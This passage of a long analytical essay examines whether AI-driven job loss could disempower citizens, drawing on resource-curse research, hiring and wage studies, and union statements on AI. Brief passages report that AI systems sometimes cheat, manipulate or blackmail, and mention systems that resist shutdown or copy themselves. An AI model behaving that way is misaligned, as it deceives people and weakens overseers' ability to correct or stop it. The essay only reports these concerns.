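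Citing other studies, Andersen and Ross say in a footnote to the same article that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Ross (2013) also concluded, in his research review *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. People living under dictatorships therefore have good reason to worry that AI income would help their rulers stay in power. The evidence gives much less reason to expect an established democracy to decay.

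Oil may even help democracy in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning, who found that Latin America's oil-rich countries had been more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that its dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich resist democracy because they expect voters to tax them. A government with oil money can pay for schools and pensions without taxing the rich, which may explain Dunning's findings. AI might not have this effect, since the rich would own much of the AI that the government wanted to tax.

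### Norway had democracy before it had oil

Ross notes that large oil discoveries do not seem to have harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. When Norway made its first big North Sea discovery at the end of the 1960s, its men and women had been voting for more than fifty years, and it already had parties, courts, newspapers and unions that could argue over who should get the money. If this is why Norway stayed democratic, other rich democracies have reason for hope, because they too would have these institutions before AI became a major source of revenue.

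Norway was also fairly rich already, and in Ross's results oil does less damage in richer countries. It depended less on oil than the Gulf states did, with fuel exports equal to 13% of its economy in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait. We can't tell from one country which of these factors protected it. Adding Britain and the United States doesn't help much, because they were also rich democracies with varied economies.

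Norwegians also kept working, and the state still needed teachers, nurses and soldiers and still taxed their pay. In the future the linking argument describes, AI would do most of that work. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive a windfall that makes its government less dependent on taxpayers, but it is still untested whether democracy can survive when the government hardly needs its people.

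### Enslaved people and pensioners

Being needed is not enough to give people political power. Enslaved Africans in the Americas grew cotton and other crops that European industry relied on, and Mitchell describes the plantations as part of what made coal-powered mass production possible. Yet the people who worked on them had no vote and no right to leave.

Borretti's formula for power can account for slavery, because it requires people to act together as well as do vital work, and slaveholders used violence and the law to stop enslaved people from acting together. But this implies that much of workers' power comes from their freedom to organize and refuse work, which depends on their rights as well as on demand for their labor. Enslaved people did take power in what is now Haiti, through an armed revolt between 1791 and 1804. That revolt was closer to the threat of revolution that Acemoglu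 and Robinson describe than to a strike.

Slavery raises another problem for the linking argument. Slaveholders denied people their freedom because they needed those people's labor and could take it by force. Dependence on people's work can therefore give the powerful a reason to oppress them as well as a reason to treat them well. A ruler who needed nobody's work would lose both reasons. This is not much comfort, since such a ruler might simply neglect people, but it means that the loss of dependence could make their treatment better or worse.

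Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, because they have political power but do little paid work. The usual reply is that their power depends on the working majority. Workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so a government that cut pensions would also anger people whose labor and taxes it needs.

The reply shows that pensioners' power might not survive the end of work, but it doesn't show that this power comes from other people's economic leverage, because workers can also protect their parents by voting. If AI left 90% of adults without paid work, they could win elections without the sympathy of those who still worked. Their difficulty would come after the election, if the government or the owners of AI ignored the result.

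### Whether votes can replace economic leverage

Two papers from 2026 make opposite predictions about this. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that lawmakers should pass a tax on AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. They expect states that lived on AI revenue to stop caring about citizens' needs, as rentier states do. They cite Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states, and say that most people in such states live in "abject poverty."

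Ross argued that high-income Arab oil states had not become democracies partly because their governments can afford to keep people content. Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states are therefore a better example of relative disempowerment, in which people live fairly well but have little say in how they are governed, than of governments leaving their people destitute.

Irwin and colleagues also warn that AI could cause a fiscal crisis, because workers would pay less tax and AI companies could move their profits to low-tax countries. A rentier state can ignore ordinary people because it is rich, but a government in fiscal crisis would be weak and desperate for money. It might have to bargain with whoever could still pay, as early modern kings did. Those would be the owners of AI companies, so ordinary people could lose influence in this case too.

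*How to Count AIs* is more optimistic. It proposes a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run, and considers the objection that such companies might come to control much of the economy. The paper answers, "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, require a company to prove itself trustworthy before it grew, or tax these companies to support people who had lost their jobs. However, the paper does not explain why governments would keep obeying voters whose work they no longer needed.

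A government's need for revenue is only one reason to serve people. Elected politicians also want to win the next election, which gives them a reason to help voters who pay no tax. For the prediction by Irwin and colleagues to come true in a democracy, elections would have to stop constraining politicians. That is possible because election results depend on people to enforce them. A leader who loses usually leaves office, partly because soldiers, officials and judges might refuse to obey one who stayed.

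Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that governments never take back the vote, so it can't settle whether they would. They justify this assumption in a footnote by saying that excluding people is hard once political parties have formed. But their own historical account includes a counterexample. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848 and took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon overthrew the republic in a coup in 1851. That democracy was only about three years old, however, so it is weak evidence about countries that have held elections for a century.

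The evidence so far favors the optimists in the case of long-established democracies, where voters have kept their power even when the state had plenty of money from sources other than taxing workers. But all of that evidence comes from countries where people still did most of the work and staffed the army, the police and the courts, so it is a weak guide to what would happen if machines took over those jobs.

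A better test would compare democracies that had come to depend on AI to different degrees, since, as Andersen and Ross showed, studying only the heavily dependent ones would be misleading. An ordinary democracy score might miss the change, because a country could keep holding fair elections that had little effect on policy. A more useful measure would be how often governments carried out policies that voters had chosen and that were costly to the owners of AI. Suppose parties in twenty countries won elections after promising to double taxes on AI companies. If governments that got little revenue from people's wages kept that promise as often as the others did, votes would have replaced much of the lost leverage, and the linking argument would fail at that step. If they broke it much more often, and differences in wealth or in the age of their democracies could not explain why, that would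 provide the evidence now missing from the argument.

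## What current job losses do and do not show

No large democracy depends on income from AI yet, so researchers can't test whether a government that did would still carry out its voters' wishes. But they can already study what has happened to hiring, pay and employment since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The claim that job loss is an early stage of disempowerment is partly about the present, and people usually cite these figures to support it.

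### Fewer young people are getting hired

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

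Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall, so a slump that hit these occupations at every age can't explain the shortfall among young workers. It remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer jobs. It came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from young people losing or leaving their jobs more often. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude there is no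 sign of job displacement across the economy.

They also say they have not shown that AI is the cause. When they adjusted for the share of workers with college degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from about 18% to 9%. That adjustment might remove part of AI's effect, because AI is especially good at the textbook knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic. They have lost about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points and might have been zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. ADP's clients in the study were larger than average and had more exposed jobs, so the 19% may well be too high for the country as a whole.

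In October 2026, the French central bank published Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI*, a study of new permanent contracts. It covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. This gap was smaller for older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss for young people at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

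Hiring can fall by 28% without reducing the number of jobs if fewer people also leave. For example, an insurer with 1,000 clerks might hire 100 a year to replace the 100 who leave. If hires and departures both fall to 72, it still has 1,000 clerks. Something like this seems to have happened in France. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending too, and that firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in their total number of employees.

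Other factors besides AI also changed job markets in these years. A Statistics Canada paper, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), lists the pandemic, population growth from immigration and trade tensions with the United States among those affecting Canada. In France, hiring of young people fell even in the occupations least exposed to AI, so the additional drop in the most exposed occupations is more informative than the overall decline.

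SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. AI has probably made some office jobs harder for young people to get, but how much harder is much less clear. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) says that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, and that employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons.

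The pattern matches the order that Drago and Laine predicted, in which companies stop recruiting junior staff before they dismiss anyone. It also matches a milder explanation, that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks and makes experience more valuable, in which case the losses might stop at the entry level. Among Americans aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen behind by 5% to 7%, and only one of the two samples showed this clearly. If that gap grows, it may only be because people who failed to get hired at 23 are now 28. Companies dismissing experienced staff, or no longer hiring them, would be better evidence for the linking argument.

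### Jobs, wages, the labor share and bargaining power

People who say AI harms workers may mean fewer jobs, lower wages, a smaller share of income going to workers, or less bargaining power. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

Computers have already pushed jobs and wages in opposite directions. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how the wages of inventory clerks fell by 13% while the number of clerks grew by 175%. The work had become easier to enter. Clerks lost bargaining power because almost anyone could replace them, even though there were far more clerk jobs.

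American payroll data show a change in employment but hardly any in wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay followed much the same trend in jobs more and less exposed to AI, for workers of every age. Their figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs that are most exposed, so they may miss some pay cuts.

The labor share can even fall while wages rise, as in the earlier example of an economy whose output quadruples. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is the likelier outcome of further automation. They start from a simple identity:

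hourly wage = labor share × output per hour

When machines take over tasks, labor's share of output falls, which lowers wages directly. But output per hour may rise enough to outweigh the loss. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all labor and capital doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. Automation that reduces labor's share can still raise wages while the share is above that level, but lowers them once the share is below it.

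They estimate that the labor share is still too high for workers' own good in all twelve rich countries they studied, and that a 1% fall in the share would raise wages in the United States by 2.4%. For example, if an hour of work produces $100 and the worker gets 60%, the wage is $60. A 1% fall would reduce the share to 59.4% but raise output to about $103.40, so the wage would rise to about $61.40. Using the same method, they attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share.

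The proof is more convincing than these numbers. Leaving out a correction that is small for the United States, their formula for the percentage rise in wages when the share falls by 1% is

λ × ln(*k*) − 1

where λ is the labor share and *k* is capital per hour worked. With a share of 60% and $150 of capital per hour, wages rise by about 2%. But if someone records the same capital as 0.15 thousand dollars, the logarithm becomes negative and the formula gives a fall of about 2%. A real economic effect can't depend on the unit of measurement, so the 2.4% and the 16% deserve little weight. It remains true that wages can rise as the share falls.

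Autor and Kausik also assume that firms compete and that new technology lowers labor's share of income. The two expect wages to fall if employers' market power lowers the share instead, as the Economic Policy Institute would argue. They warn that even if wages rise, a falling share could concentrate wealth and threaten the stability of democratic governments, unless workers owned a good part of the capital.

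None of the employment studies measures bargaining power, which matters most to the linking argument. It may have weakened in the United States, where hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 for workers of every age and level of exposure to AI. A worker who can't easily find another job is in a weaker position to ask for a raise, even if nobody has cut her pay or threatened to replace her. But the slowdown also occurred in unexposed jobs, so it is hard to attribute to AI.

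### How competition and prices could change the outcome

In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might keep replacing workers with AI even after it began to hurt their own profits. Because workers are also customers, layoffs reduce sales, but the company that makes them keeps the whole saving and shares the lost sales with all its competitors.

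Suppose ten identical companies pay workers $100 for a job that AI can do for $30, so each replacement saves $70. Workers spend half their income on what these companies sell, and people who lose their jobs recover 30% of their old income from new work or benefits. Each replacement then costs the ten companies a total of $35 in sales, but the company that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of that.

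The cost of fitting AI into the business limits how far each company goes. If that cost is $1 for the first 1% of jobs and rises by $1 with each further 1%, a company acting alone will automate until the cost reaches $66.50, its saving minus its own lost sales, and will replace about two thirds of its workers. If the ten companies could act as one, they would stop at $35 and replace about a third. In general, each company automates the fraction (*s* − *d*/*N*)/*c* of its jobs, while (*s* − *d*)/*c* would be best for them all, where *s* is the saving, *d* is the lost sales, *N* is the number of companies and *c* is how steeply the cost rises.

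Whatever the others do, each company earns more by automating two thirds of its jobs, so none would keep a voluntary promise to stop earlier, even if it foresaw the lost sales. A monopoly would avoid the problem because it would bear all the lost sales itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would support people without changing the companies' incentive. Retraining would help by getting people back into paid work, but only a tax on automation would remove the problem completely. In the example, a tax of $31.50 per replaced worker would make each company stop at a third of its jobs.

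The assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products is unrealistic for insurance or software, but it makes more sense if the ten companies stand for a large part of the economy. For the model to apply, layoffs would also have to reduce total income, and American payroll data show no widespread displacement so far. The model is therefore a reason to worry about what competition might do later, not evidence that Block or any other company has already automated too much. It gives some support to the view of Kulveit and colleagues that competition can lead to an outcome that no owner wants. But it also implies that owners as a group would gain from the right tax, so workers might not have to fight for that tax alone.

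AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) is more hopeful, provided AI turns out to be far better than people at the work it takes over. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task. If AI does it for $95, the person loses the work, customers save only $5, and the machine's owner gets $95. If AI does it for $1, customers have $99 left to spend on other things, including work that machines still do badly. Much of that money would go to workers such as nurses, cooks and mechanics.

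In the 18th century, 80% to 90% of American workers were in agriculture, and today fewer than 2% are. Machines made corn so cheap that a pound now costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shops, which still need workers. Real income per worker has risen about 25-fold since the late 18th century.

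This depends on companies passing their savings on. Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to bring greater productivity gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. They also expected a moderately negative effect on employment. If an insurer does a $100 task for $1 and still charges $95, its owners get the benefit that the hopeful account promises to customers. Competition might eventually force the price down, but the firms don't seem to expect that soon.

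The two accounts appear to disagree about the effect of better AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect it to make excessive automation worse. Much of the difference depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs. If they recovered all their lost income, the layoff model would have no lost sales and therefore no trap. AI Frontiers accepts that rapid job loss could overwhelm people before they found new work, and that workers would receive a tiny share of income if AI did everything.

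Until then, the hopeful account implies that some workers could gain leverage. If the economy relied on machines for most tasks and on people for a few essential ones, those people could halt much of it by striking. They might have more structural power than ever shortly before AI learned to do their jobs too.

### Normal automation first

Leicht also expects a long period in which most people can still find work. In *AI & Jobs: Two Phases Of Automation* (July 2025), he argues that people who expect ordinary automation and people who expect mass displacement may both be right, but about different periods.

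In Leicht's first phase, AI is better than people at some narrow kinds of work. A software company might still need engineers to manage its AI agents and do the parts of the job that agents can't. Demand for software could grow as it gets cheaper, and people who lost one kind of work would move to another. Leicht expected this phase to begin within a year or two. The second phase starts when agents can work without people in their fields, and can do so many kinds of work that displaced workers have too few other jobs to move to. Comparative advantage might keep some people employed for a while, but AI would keep getting cheaper and wages can fall only so far. Leicht guessed that the second phase would follow about five years after the first, because AI would struggle with fuzzy or physical tasks and political opposition would slow its spread.

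If he is right, employment could look healthy for years even if the linking argument is true, just as it would if the argument were false. Suppose someone gives the argument a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the chance of only mild effects on employment by 2026 was 90% if it is right and 95% if it is wrong. After seeing mild effects, she should lower her estimate only to about 49%.

Defenders of the argument can therefore reasonably say that today's employment figures don't refute it, but for the same reason they can't cite those figures as much support. A young graduate who can't find office work may be an early casualty of a process that ends with governments and citizens powerless, or she may be in the same position as workers displaced by earlier waves of automation. Leicht adds that advocates who predict immediate upheaval will lose credibility with politicians when it doesn't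 arrive, just as larger reforms become urgent.

Even much larger job losses wouldn't settle whether humans will be disempowered. They would show that AI could replace most workers, but voters might still force governments to tax AI companies and support everyone else.

### Indicators of lost leverage

Leicht wants better data on automation from official statisticians and AI companies. He complained that Anthropic's figures on how people used its AI model Claude covered mostly chat and left out business use. Anthropic's later releases include use through other companies' software, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment still fell most where people used Claude to do tasks for them.

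More detailed data of this kind would show the second phase coming, but not whether people had lost power. In another post, *AI & Jobs: Leverage without Labor*, Leicht suggests judging full automation by whether people "retain the power to defend favourable arrangements." Several measures could help track whether they do.

| Measure | If the linking argument is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
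| Output that a strike can stop | Falls across most of the economy | Holds up, or moves to other essential jobs |
| Share of tax revenue drawn from work | Falls, and governments then neglect voters | Holds up, or falls without that result |
| Share of important decisions made without people | Rises, and people lose the ability to reverse them | Rises only where people can still reverse them |
| Work that displaced people find | Little, or work that nobody urgently needs | Jobs with similar pay and bargaining power |

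The strike measure could give the earliest warning. Suppose a strike by 1,000 dock workers stops 80% of a port's cargo today, and a strike of the same size stops 20% five years later. The workers have lost most of their leverage, even if they all still have jobs and good pay. Researchers would have to compare ports that had automated with ports that hadn't, because a new law against picketing or a rival port nearby could also weaken a strike. They would also have to study strikes across the economy, because truck drivers or electricians might have gained the leverage that dock workers lost.

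Tax figures are harder to interpret, although they are easier to get. A fall in the share of tax revenue that comes from wages may mean that a government depends less on workers. But the share would also fall if voters elected a party that doubled taxes on AI companies, which would be a sign that voters still influenced policy. The figure is useful only alongside a record of which policies governments adopted and who wanted them.

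The share of decisions made without people comes closest to measuring whether humanity as a whole is losing control, because it covers owners as well as workers. Counting the decisions that a person signs off could overstate human control, since a bank employee might approve 500 loans an hour without reading them. It would be better to record how often people tried to overrule an AI system, whether they succeeded and what they lost by trying.

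## What unions have said, signed and done

Union documents can show whether unions believe the linking argument. A union that believed all of it would say that AI eliminates jobs, that AI weakens workers' power, that this harms democracy, and that humanity could lose control of AI. It would also explain how these claims connect, because someone can fear both layoffs and rogue AI without thinking that one leads to the other.

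### Four claims in four union texts

Four American union texts set out positions on AI. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists eight principles for protecting workers. The federation has 65 unions and 15 million workers, according to Fortune (2026). Its June 2026 convention resolution, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), includes a long passage on AI. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), whose members also include nurses and public employees, adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* on July 18. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) is Resolution 77 of AFSCME, a public employees' union, whose executive board and one local branch submitted it to the union's August convention.

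| Text | AI costs jobs | AI weakens workers' power | This harms democracy | Humanity could lose control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO principles | Yes, without safeguards | Yes, through surveillance and union-busting | Partly | No |
| AFL-CIO resolution | Yes | Yes, through surveillance and lost rights | Partly | No |
| AFT resolution | Yes | Yes | Yes, through inequality | No |
| AFSCME Resolution 77 | Yes | Partly, by limiting bargaining | No | No |

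All four texts connect AI with job loss, but none predicts that AI will do most paid work. In its principles, the AFL-CIO warns against using AI to "jettison millions of workers from their jobs," but accepts that new technology creates industries and jobs. Its convention resolution calls AI "often fundamentally flawed." AFSCME says that a federal budget law has left state and local governments short of money, and that officials are using AI as an excuse when they cut jobs and services.

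The argument linking job loss to disempowerment assumes AI that does the work better or more cheaply than people. If the software is bad, an employer who fires people may have to rehire them, as Ford did with its engineers, and workers keep their leverage. But a government office can put up with bad software for longer than a carmaker can. Someone who applies for food assistance can't go to a competitor, so her state could replace its caseworkers with a system that makes more mistakes and face little pressure to rehire the caseworkers. AFSCME's members could therefore lose their jobs permanently even if AI never matches them at the work.

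The unions mostly describe a different danger to workers' power from the one in the linking argument. The AFL-CIO warns that surveillance systems can alert managers when employees talk in a bathroom or say the word "union," and that employers can manipulate schedules to prevent organizing. AFSCME complains that public employers avoid negotiating over AI by calling its use a management right. These are attacks on associational power, which workers can lose while their employer needs them as much as ever, as truck drivers did.

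All four texts call for more collective bargaining, and the Economic Policy Institute also wants workers to have "countervailing power." But the right to bargain gives workers less power if their strikes can't disrupt anything, and none of the four texts addresses that possibility. According to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*, the AFL-CIO plans to add at least 2 million members by 2032. Recruiting makes sense if unions are weak because too few workers belong to them, but it would help much less if employers no longer needed those workers.

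Aaron Novik, an Amazon organizer, has come closer to the linking argument. In June 2025, the news agency AFP quoted him calling the loss of workers' power to withhold their labor "a real existential issue." The linking argument predicts this loss, but Novik may have meant only that it threatens unions, which would lose much of their reason to exist if their members could not strike. "Existential" need not refer to humanity. AFT (2026), for example, used "existential threat" for the danger that the AI industry's debts pose to its members' retirement savings.

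Britain's TUC has also published the view that workers could lose their leverage. Adam Cantwell-Corn called their present advantage a window, because employers still need workers' help to make AI useful. His view is close to the claim that AI weakens workers by making them less necessary. But the legal right he wants in return for that help concerns how employers use AI, and it would not stop a company from developing a system that nobody could control.

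Three of the four American texts describe AI as a danger to democracy. In its principles, the AFL-CIO mainly blames misinformation and deepfakes, which could sway an election even if no one lost a job to AI. It comes closer to the linking argument when it says that AI "strengthens, rather than weakens, democratic institutions" if workers have a real voice in it. The 2026 resolution calls unregulated AI a danger to "the very fabric of our democracy" and accuses technology billionaires of spending a fortune on politics to block regulation.

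Delegates at the same convention passed a separate resolution on democracy. The North Shore AFL-CIO's summary of the resolution covers voting rights, gerrymandering, campaign finance and press freedom, but not AI. It describes attacks on democratic institutions as threats to workers, whereas in the argument linking job loss to AI risk, workers lose power first and democracy weakens as a result.

The AFT makes a similar argument but bases it on the concentration of wealth. It says that working people face "declining economic power" while the gains from AI go to a few billionaires, investors and companies, and that "economic inequality weakens democracy." Kulveit and colleagues instead expect people to lose influence because governments will stop needing their work and taxes, which could happen even if wealth were fairly evenly spread.

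The AFT's demands reflect this difference. It wants a "tech tax" on AI profits, automation and data centers to pay for schools, pensions and retraining. Someone convinced by the linking argument might worry that a government funded mainly by such a tax would depend more on AI companies than on working people. Drago and Laine treat that kind of dependence as a sign that the intelligence curse is taking hold, but the AFT does not raise the problem.

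None of the four texts warns that humanity could lose control of AI. The AFL-CIO wants workers to be able to override AI decisions, especially where lives are at stake. This would let a nurse overrule a faulty alarm, but it would not help if a company lost control of a far more capable system in its own lab. The AFT cites warnings about AI leaving decisions on war to "a powerful few," but those warnings are about the people who would hold that power.

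AFSCME comes closest to the safety literature when it points out that AI systems sometimes "cheat, manipulate and blackmail." Safety researchers study such behavior because a system that blackmails people might also resist being shut down. The union lists it after invented statistics and biased data, as another fault in an unreliable product. In response, it opposes letting AI make decisions that determine people's rights.

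### Weingarten's warnings about rogue AI

In September 2026, AFT president Randi Weingarten went much further than the resolution her union had adopted two months earlier. She wrote that warnings about rogue AI agents dominating or even extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction," according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. The summary of her column, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), calls on officials to make safety as important as innovation.

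Weingarten (2026) made her fullest statement on December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*. She called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until independent experts could verify enforceable safeguards. She also wants to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems modify themselves to become more capable.

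Weingarten gives reasons for the pause that any AI safety group would recognize. She says that AI is developing faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and that some of those building it are warning about the danger. She also writes that companies are racing ahead with too little regard for workers' economic security, and that workers should not bear the burden of the change. But she does not argue that people who lose their jobs also lose the power to control AI, and her main case for a pause does not depend on AI replacing teachers.

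Weingarten came closer to joining the two concerns earlier in 2026. In *The Race Around AI*, she wrote that keeping human beings in charge of society "also means" making sure they have a living wage, affordable health care, a dignified retirement and the freedom to form unions. This could be a version of the linking argument, in which people who can't earn a living or organize have little say in how society is run. She could also be defining "in charge" to include having a decent income. She adds that many Americans are struggling "even without" the changes brought by AI, so she seems to be presenting the two concerns together without deriving one from the other.

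The December essay is good evidence of what Weingarten believes, but weaker evidence of what the AFT's 1.875 million members believe. She writes her call in the first person, and the resolution adopted in July contains no demand for a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

Other prominent union leaders have mostly talked about jobs and profits. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* describes a press conference with Senator Sanders at which AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous." Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, complained that "a handful of billionaires want all the profits." Fain is also pressing for a 32-hour work week, which assumes employers will still need people for those hours. In October, Shuler described AI as the biggest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to the Swedish magazine Arbetsvärlden's *Trump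 och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026).

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026, several union bodies endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which comes much closer to the linking argument than anything they had written themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published it after a meeting in New Orleans. The declaration's preamble describes a "race to replace" people, in which AI first takes over creative work, counseling, care and companionship, and later most jobs and decisions. According to the preamble, this would place "ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines."

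The preamble follows the order of the linking argument, from replaced workers to concentrated power, but omits the reason for expecting one to lead to the other, which is that employers and governments serve people partly because they need their work. The phrase "institutions and their machines" doesn't specify who would hold the power, so a union member could read it as a warning about employers, and someone worried about rogue AI could read it as one about the machines.

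The principles call for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for developing it and broad scientific consensus that companies can do so "safely and controllably". They also demand off-switches for powerful systems and oppose designs that allow AI to copy itself or resist shutdown. Under one principle, AI development must not irreversibly limit humanity's control over its future.

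The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), names the AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute among the supporters, but not the AFL-CIO itself. According to the release, participants drafted the 33 principles at several workshops.

But only the institute signed the preamble. The text below it says that the signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles." A union could therefore endorse the declaration without accepting its account of how replacing workers leads to concentrated power. It could even disagree with a particular principle, such as the ban on superintelligence, if it accepted the general spirit.

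The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's supplemental statement, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), supports the spirit of the declaration's principles and repeats their five broad headings, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge," but does not mention superintelligence. It then lists the AFL-CIO's own eight priorities, beginning with labor rights and collective bargaining, which the declaration leaves out.

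The statement also disputes the future described in the preamble. It says that people should not treat AI adoption as inevitable, and that the technology has limits and "does not supersede" the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. If that stays true, employers will keep needing those workers, who will keep much of their leverage. Someone who holds this view therefore has little reason to accept the argument linking labor concerns to catastrophic AI risk. The institute still has good reason to express this view when unions are bargaining, because workers who believe they are about to become useless may accept worse terms.

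The declaration does call for broadly shared prosperity, and for democratic support before AI transforms work. These demands give power to voters, who might accept the loss of a few thousand jobs in exchange for cheaper services. The people doing those jobs would probably decide differently if collective bargaining gave them the power. A union that saw the declaration as a plan for protecting workers' leverage would probably have pressed for bargaining rights in the main text, but the Tech Institute was content to add them in a separate statement.

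Endorsing the declaration was also unlikely to upset many members. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with it, 69% wanted a prohibition on superintelligence until it was proven safe, and 80% preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated development. The individual signatories had differing politics and included the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

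The institute brought some of these people together again on September 15 at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI technology. Both wanted tougher rules at home. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to union leaders, reported in *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) that Weingarten and Shuler also appeared there. Their appearance is weak evidence that they support a treaty, since Bannon spoke at the same event and called for a different policy toward China.

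### The letter to Congress

Unions and safety groups have also signed a joint letter to Congress about protecting workers, which appears in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The think tank led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, We Build Progress and Workshop. The AFL-CIO, AFT and AFSCME signed the letter, as did unions of service, communications, food and film workers. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for AI rules, also signed. Forty organizations sent the letter, and the Future of Life Institute and the charity Oxfam America added their names later, bringing the total to 42.

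The letter warns that employers' use of AI could lead to discrimination, invade workers' privacy and damage families' economic stability. It asks Congress to set a national minimum of protection centered on workers' rights and livelihoods, while leaving states free to pass stronger laws. It also asks a House Democratic commission on AI to listen to members who understand labor protections. It makes no request about superintelligence, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk.

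The letter refers to "AI safety measures" in a passage about opinion polls. It reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favor keeping existing rules for AI security. The organizations cite these figures to show that the public wants regulation, but they don't mention extinction or systems that escape control.

The declaration that unions endorsed calls for a ban on superintelligence but not for collective bargaining. The Future of Life Institute signed the letter, which calls for protection at work but not for a ban on superintelligence. The letter doesn't mention collective bargaining by name either, so the declaration's omission of it doesn't necessarily mean that the safety groups opposed it.

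The declaration is poor evidence that SAG-AFTRA now thinks job loss leads to human disempowerment, just as the letter is poor evidence that the Future of Life Institute now thinks workplace surveillance is the main danger from AI. Both organizations could have signed because they wanted allies and agreed with the demands.

### Unions that gain from the AI boom

The split over data centers shows that AI gives some workers more leverage, at least for now. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes data centers as a lifeline for electricians, carpenters and plumbers. Private spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers was nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, while spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July. In Northern Virginia, data center work has allowed Local 26 of the International Brotherhood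 of Electrical Workers (IBEW) to take on hundreds of new apprentices.

North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026 to train construction workers. In April the coalition announced a labor agreement for building an Oracle and OpenAI data center campus in Michigan. Some trade unions have also joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data center construction, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

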